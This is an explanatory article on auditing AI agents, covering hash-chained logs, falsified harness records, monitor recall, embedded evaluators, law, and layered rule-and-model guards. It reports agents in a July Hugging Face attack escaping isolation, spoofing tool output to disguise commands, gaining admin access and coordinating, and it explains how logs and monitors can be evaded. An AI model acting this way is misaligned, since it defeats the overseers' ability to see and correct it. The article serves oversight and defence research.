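`hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1), n, contents(n))`

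Suppose an employee changes entry 4,812 from "refused" to "allowed". The entry no longer matches its stored hash, so anyone who recalculates the hash will notice. If the employee replaces that hash too, entry 4,813 no longer matches its hash, which was calculated using the old one. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate the hash of every entry from 4,812 to the end of the log.

Software can do that in moments, so a chain alone gives little protection against somebody who controls the whole log. The outsider also needs a hash that this person can't alter. If the shop sends its auditor the latest hash every night, any later change to an entry covered by that hash will produce a mismatch. The auditor's copy also makes it possible to detect that the log's last entries have been cut off. Without such a copy, the shortened log would pass the check, and *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges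 this weakness in its own log. But an employee could still falsify today's entries before tonight's hash goes out.

Designers disagree about how much this proves. Hashes can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal. The description of Mandato, a similar system that adds timestamped checkpoints, claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. That claim is less accurate, because it can only be true of entries that were in the log at a checkpoint.

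A chained log doesn't have to keep personal data forever. aiAuthZ encrypts sensitive contents and erases them after a set period, but keeps the decisions and hashes. An auditor can still check the chain afterwards, but can't replay a decision that depended on the erased data.

### Replaying a decision

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) explains how a third party can recheck a decision made by fixed rules. For the $250 refund, the auditor would:

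1. recalculate the chain and compare it with the hash received earlier
2. check the digital signatures on the recorded facts and confirm that the facts belong to this refund
3. run version 7 of the refund policy on those facts
4. compare the result with the recorded verdict

Applying the rules again should produce the same refusal, because the refund exceeds $200, the goods are not faulty and no manager has approved it. Any other result would mean the recorder malfunctioned or the auditor received the wrong facts or rules. The comparison requires no judgement, so a program can repeat it for every entry in the log.

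A model-based monitor's verdict is much harder to replay. The auditor would need the same model, instructions and input, and might still get a different answer. The model may also be unavailable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so METR could not query it.

### What a valid log leaves unproved

Every entry could pass this replay even if the agent leaked data daily, because the agent might have used a route that bypassed the recorder, the recorded facts might have been false, or the rule might have been wrong.

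Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain exposes a record that was false when it was written. The harness, the software that runs an agent and calls its tools, usually writes the record. In 14 runs they made a coding harness leave the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

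Records can also have gaps without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor checking what the agent had attempted would not have found them.

An outsider can't reliably detect an altered record by reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

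Zhao proves a more general limit. A company might claim that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the company in March, with only the log kept by the agent's own software as evidence. The claim would be false if the agent had also sent an unapproved email that the software left out of the log. But the log would be the same, including its signatures and hashes, as if that email had never been sent. No method that reads only this log can distinguish the two cases, so none can safely confirm the claim.

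Disproving the claim can be much easier. In Zhao's invented example, the mail gateway shows that a particular email left the company, and the approval server's complete log contains no approval for it. That one email refutes the claim even if many other records are missing. If the server's log for that hour is lost, the email has to be judged "undecidable", since an approval may have existed.

To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record that the agent's software does not write and that would show any unapproved email. Zhao counts a mail gateway run by another team as independent, but an outsider may reasonably want more independence, since both teams work for the same company. For refunds, the shop's bank could provide an independent record, because its statements list every payment whether or not the recorder logged it. No outsider would normally have a similar list of the files an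 agent read.

### Adding a second record

Dai and colleagues built a second record for coding agents. A separate process logs every program started, every file changed, and all traffic between the harness and the model. An automatic comparison then looks for items that appear in only one record.

The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before testing this method on runs with GPT-5.5, where it found 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented or changed items raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the method found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Adding exceptions after reading the records cut this to one. Anyone who adopts the method should therefore expect to spend some time adjusting it to each harness.

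The second record also needs to cover more than the model's traffic. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so both records of the conversation contained the same false result. The log of programs still held the failed test's return code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

None of this protects against an operator who rewrites both records. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the second record exactly. This is good evidence when the operator uses another company's model, but it would be much weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, which provide the models their own staff use. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the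 framework.

Two complete records can agree and still be wrong. The replay of the $250 refund confirms that the returns database listed the goods as not faulty, but the database could be wrong. A record of a manager's click doesn't show that the manager understood the request. The log also can't show that the shop intended the limit to be $200, and a mathematical proof about a policy can't show that the policy is the one the shop intended.

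### Missing and false entries in the Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the July attack shows how much these gaps can matter. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

Because the messages were a separate record, METR could use them to check how complete the transcripts were. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small amount, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent history. Some also appeared to end early.

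The false entries affected over 7% of the transcripts. They came from agents that had broken out of their isolated environments and replaced part of the software that carries out tool calls to disguise their commands. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain over these transcripts would have protected the false entries just as well as the true ones.

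METR found at least 96 such transcripts. All the false entries it identified were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible. But its automated search missed some cases, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The message board was also an imperfect second record, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had deleted or changed many messages but could not rule it out.

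### What an absence of alerts can show

A confirmed alert proves that a behaviour happened at least once, and an outsider who can read the run can verify this. An absence of alerts shows that the behaviour is rare, but only if the monitor would probably have caught it.

Suppose a monitor checks 10 million independent runs for attempts to steal data and raises no alerts. If a share p of runs contain such an attempt and the monitor's recall is r, the chance of no alerts is

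`(1 − p × r)^10,000,000`

With 80% recall, the chance of seeing no alerts falls to 5% when p is about 3.75 in 10 million, and is lower for any higher p. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3.75 runs in 10 million contain an attempt. At that rate, a billion runs would contain about 375 attempts.

The limit depends directly on recall:

| Recall over all 10 million runs | Upper limit per 10 million runs |
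|---|---|
| 80% | about 3.75 |
| 40% | about 7.5 |
| 8% | about 37 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| Unknown | none |

OpenAI's monitor went five months without a real alert of the highest severity, but OpenAI could not confidently measure the monitor's recall. An outsider therefore can't use this result to estimate the rate of attempts, or even to set an upper limit on it. If recall is unknown, it could be zero, and a monitor with zero recall would raise no real alerts however common the attempts were.

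The 8% in the table is the overall recall of a monitor that reads a random 10% of runs and catches 80% of the attempts in them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment from March, recommended raising the coverage of Anthropic's Claude Code monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that recall is the same for all attempts. Neither was true of the July attack, when about 700 agents joined one operation. If the same cause leads hundreds of agents to misbehave, 10 million runs provide far fewer than 10 million independent chances to observe the problem. METR suggests that a signal that triggers misbehaviour in an agent could also affect the model monitoring it. Recall might then be high in tests but close to zero during a coordinated attack.

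The recall figure usually comes from examples the company wrote or collected. An outsider needs to know what the examples were, whether they resemble the behaviour in question, and whether the company tuned the monitor on them. The result also applies only to the agents and tasks in the sample, so a new model may need a new measurement.

### A score for missing evidence

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, July 2026) proposes a measure of whether a run's records contain enough to reconstruct the decision behind a safety claim. Its software checks for 12 items, including the exact model version, the tools and permissions, the raw messages and the identity of any monitor. Each item scores 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the overall score is the average.

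Four records scored between 0.458 and 0.833, though Solozobov wrote the example that scored highest. Two public records scored 0.458, but one did not identify any monitor or scorer, and the other had gaps in its messages and tool calls. An auditor would therefore learn more from the list of gaps than from the score.

A companion check tests whether a named monitor scored every risky action. One invented run passed because the monitor scored all three risky actions. Another failed because the same monitor scored only one of three, leaving out a transfer and a deletion. Solozobov states that passing shows only that the monitor scored the actions, not that it judged them correctly. A monitor that rated every action harmless would pass. The current version also doesn't record what the monitor could read, so a score based on the command alone counts the same as one based on the full run.

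The metric is at an early stage. Solozobov chose the 12 items alone, and two of them can earn credit for information that doesn't come from the run's record. The top verdict requires full credit for evidence that someone could rerun the decision under different conditions, but the software never gives more than half credit for that item. No record could have earned the top verdict, so it means little that all four missed it. The metric is more useful as a checklist of what to keep than as a measure of safety.

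### Letting evaluators inside

A log can't show a monitor's recall. To measure it, somebody, preferably from outside the monitor's developer, has to give the monitor examples of known misbehaviour and count how many it catches. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the company's offices.

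Such evaluators could examine the monitoring systems, sandboxes, training environments and unreleased models. They could also interview staff, attend meetings and read agent logs and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues want them to establish whether monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harm, and whether people respond properly to alerts. They would also test whether agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the models show signs of deception or other worrying behaviour.

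Two trials took place in 2026:

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR employee | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack |
| Result | Several previously unknown vulnerabilities | An account of what the agents did and why |

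At OpenAI, the evaluators agreed to answer seven questions, which did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. The evaluators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 that partly overlapped with the first.

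There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. METR saw no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any.

Independence has limits when the company controls access. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing else redacted was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it only had METR reword one minor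 point.

Charnock and colleagues argue for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company being assessed could remove sensitive details but not findings it disliked, and evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to its board. Companies have reason to be cautious, because evaluators may see trade secrets or find something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. The proposed safeguards include supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take away. Banks and nuclear plants already host inspectors. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

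An investigation after an incident may need more time than the OpenAI trial allowed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including tracing the behaviour back to the model's training, could take weeks or months.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This duty does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Older work, including the paper by Kaptein and colleagues, gives the superseded date of August 2026.

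Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants probably does, while the shop's refund agent probably doesn't. Zhao points out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could probably comply by keeping a log that only its own software writes, but an outsider couldn't confirm that such a log is complete.

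California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of AI. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law does not require a log of each agent's actions or an independent audit.

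Illinois' SB 315 goes further on audits. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". These developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so a company could probably pass without anyone measuring its monitors' recall, unless it has promised to measure it in its published framework.

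## Can one approach cover what the other misses?

A fixed rule can check that the refund agent's email is going to the address on file, and a language model can check whether the text reveals another customer's details. Using both should catch more problems than using either alone. How many more depends on which result takes precedence when they disagree and on whether they miss the same cases.

### Rules first, then a model

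Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, describe a single checkpoint for all of an organisation's agents. It converts every proposed action, from a tap on a phone screen to a tool call, into one format and sends it through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules check the type of action, its target and the agent's permissions. They can allow, refuse or rewrite the action, or require a final review.
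2. Fixed rules compare the action's content with sensitive values from earlier in the session. If one agent looked up a customer's phone number, they can recognise that number in an email that another agent tries to send.
3. A small language model judges whatever the rules have not settled.
4. A larger model decides the cases that the small model could not settle or that the rules marked for review.

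On 300 cases that Chen and colleagues wrote themselves, the rules alone gave the right answer 280 times, and adding the models raised this to 281. The full system blocked about 95% of the harmful actions. It also blocked 10 of the 128 harmless actions. Those 10 contained values, such as order numbers, that looked like private data.

The models mattered much more on AgentDojo-Traj, a collection of 1,220 recorded actions from another team. Chen and colleagues compared the four stages with using the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on every action:

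| | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 347 of 352 (98.6%) | 99 of 868 (11.4%) |
| All four stages | 340 of 352 (96.6%) | 17 of 868 (2.0%) |

The four stages avoided 82 false blocks but missed seven more unsafe actions. An early approval is final, and in five of the 12 misses the small model approved the action, so the larger one never reviewed it. The results also depend on the larger model. With Gemini 3 Flash in the last stage, the system caught 98.3% of unsafe actions but blocked 8.2% of safe ones.

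The larger model reviewed only 41% of the actions, which should make the system cheaper than using it on all of them. But the small model read every action, because the rules settled none of these cases. The rules took less than half a millisecond in 99% of cases, but Chen and colleagues give no times or prices for the model stages. This test used recorded actions, so it could not measure task completion. In 98 live runs on a simulated Android phone, the system blocked 82.5% of attacks and 3.4% of harmless tasks, though in some of the attacks it missed, the agent never reached the harmful step.

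A similar design in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) lets the model add to the rules' verdict only when the model is confident. On 630 actions, this cut the share of harmful actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false-positive rate at 2.1%. In an earlier version, a model judged every action, and the false-positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

### A model supplies the facts, and rules decide

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a narrower job. When the refund agent proposes an email, ordinary code checks simple facts, such as whether the task permits sending email. A model then answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the address came from the user, from a trusted record or from text that an attacker could have planted. Fixed rules turn these answers into a verdict, and one of them refuses any target that came from planted text.

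A model also drafts the rules before deployment. A program called Z3 then searches all possible combinations of facts for one where the rules would allow something the security requirements forbid. If it finds one, the model must revise the rules. People review the final version.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions in outside material. The table gives results without ActGov, then with it. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack.

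| Agent model | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

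ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but most agents completed fewer tasks. The loss was much larger on tasks unlike those used to develop the rules. With rules developed on AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 10% of AgentDyn tasks, and with rules developed on AgentDyn it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks. No attacks succeeded in either case, mainly because the rules blocked so much. A company that gave its agents a new kind of work would probably have to develop the rules again. Zhang and colleagues describe the checks as fast but report no times or costs.

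Z3's search covers the rules but not the facts that the model supplies to them. If an attacker's ticket misleads the model into recording that the attacker's address came from the customer, a rule that allows email to customer-supplied addresses will let the attacker receive the data. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model's facts were wrong.

Chen and colleagues adapted another system, VeriSafe, which applies fixed logic to a short description of each action to decide whether to block it. When handwritten code supplied the descriptions, the system blocked 28.9% of attacks and 4.0% of harmless actions. When GPT-4o supplied them, it blocked 43.1% of attacks but also 16.6% of harmless actions. GPT-4o recognised more of the dangerous actions, but it also classed some ordinary chats and emails as sending data outside, so the fixed logic blocked them. The average check took 1.2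 seconds with GPT-4o, compared with under 0.1 milliseconds with handwritten code.

### Checks that let the agent revise

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which checks an agent before it changes a record or gives up on a customer's problem. For a change to a record, code first checks what it can from the records, such as whether a booking is less than 24 hours old. A decision model, the type Beno tested, then gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. A fixed formula combines the answers, since a cancellation may be valid for any of several reasons.

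If a proposal fails the check, the agent receives a list of the problems. It can then revise a proposed change to a record twice, or a proposal to give up once. After that, its next proposal goes ahead unchecked, so a mistaken check cannot hold the agent up indefinitely, but a persistent agent can still break a rule.

The tests covered ordinary mistakes, so they provide no attack success rate. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts rose for all eight models, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The gain did not appear in a test where a different model played the customer. In the airline tasks, the share rose for four of six models and fell for two.

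An airline test with GPT-4.1 as the agent compared parts of the system:

| Check | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Decision model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement, though small differences mean little with 50 tasks and one attempt at each. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back for reconsideration helped as much as the full system, so some agents may benefit mainly from a second attempt.

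In a replay of 260 airline changes, the decision model caught only 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and wrongly flagged two of the 159 correct ones. Even with perfect answers to the questions, it would have missed 42 of the incorrect changes because they broke none of the conditions in those questions. The questions covered the airline's policy, and these changes were wrong for other reasons, such as not matching what the customer had asked for.

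The checks cost about $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. These figures leave out the agent's extra work. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 read about 28% more text per run with JevAct than without it.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a rule-based recorder and a model-based monitor each miss 10% of harmful actions of the same kind, and an action runs only if both allow it. Out of 1,000 such actions, the recorder misses 100. If the monitor's errors are independent of the recorder's, the monitor misses 10% of those 100, so 10 actions (1%) get through. If both miss the same actions, all 100 (10%) get through, as many as with the recorder alone.

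The second layer also adds false blocks. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions and their errors are independent, together they wrongly block just under 4%. Over 100,000 harmless actions, that is almost 2,000 more interruptions than with one layer. An operator could instead block an action only when both layers flag it. With independent errors, false blocks would fall to 0.04%, but 19% of harmful actions would get through.

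*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether real errors are independent, using 560 actions that a monitor should block. The rules were 174 text patterns, and the language models judged the same actions:

| Layers | Missed by each | Expected to pass both if independent | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

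Adding rules to a model therefore helped much more than adding a second model with a similar miss rate. Models from different companies also tended to miss the same actions. But only seven actions got past both layers, so the match between the rules' expected and actual figures does not prove that the rules and the models make errors independently. Their errors overlapped considerably more on risky commands that another team collected.

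Independence also helps little if a layer misses too much. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud services and similar systems, so even if their misses were independent of a model's, adding them would stop only about half of what the model missed. Yang then wrote extra rules for cloud services. These cut the rules' miss rate across all 560 actions by a fifth, but they caught nothing that had got past any group of three models. A company therefore has to measure the whole system to know what a new layer adds.

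None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on misleading the model.

### Gaps that remain

Multiplying the two miss rates works only for threats that both layers can recognise. Rules may miss every malicious edit inside a file that the agent is allowed to change, which would leave the combined miss rate for those edits at the model's 10%. This matters because a substantial share of benchmark runs need a judgement about content. Neither layer can detect the scheduling assistant's leak if both examine one run at a time.

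Combined defenses can be weaker than the strictest one alone. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), a sandbox without network access prevented every leak, but secrets got out once a separate program could send requests that a guard had approved after checking only their destination.

Activity that neither layer monitors limits how much the two can detect together. Suppose both layers monitor the same 80% of an agent's actions, and harmful actions are equally common in the other 20%. If one layer misses 10% of the harmful actions it monitors, 28% of all harmful actions go undetected. Adding a second, independent layer with the same miss rate reduces this to 20.8%, but more layers monitoring the same activity cannot bring it below 20%. OpenAI's unmonitored evaluations in July were a gap of this kind.

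Checks in different places can miss the same activity. Toyoda and colleagues analysed a design that combines the permission checks in an agent's own software with a gateway in front of its tools. Five paths, including tasks the agent gives to the computer's scheduler, escape every check outside the operating-system kernel, so the combined design misses them all. Adding a kernel check would reveal most of this activity, but not the message text that a model would need to judge it.

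Blocking can limit what a tool does when observation misses it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a tool bypasses a check if its developer forgets to connect the two. If the operating system refuses all network connections except those that pass through the check, such a tool cannot send an email or take a payment. It can still change local files or pass data to another program on the same machine, so the operator has to restrict those routes separately.
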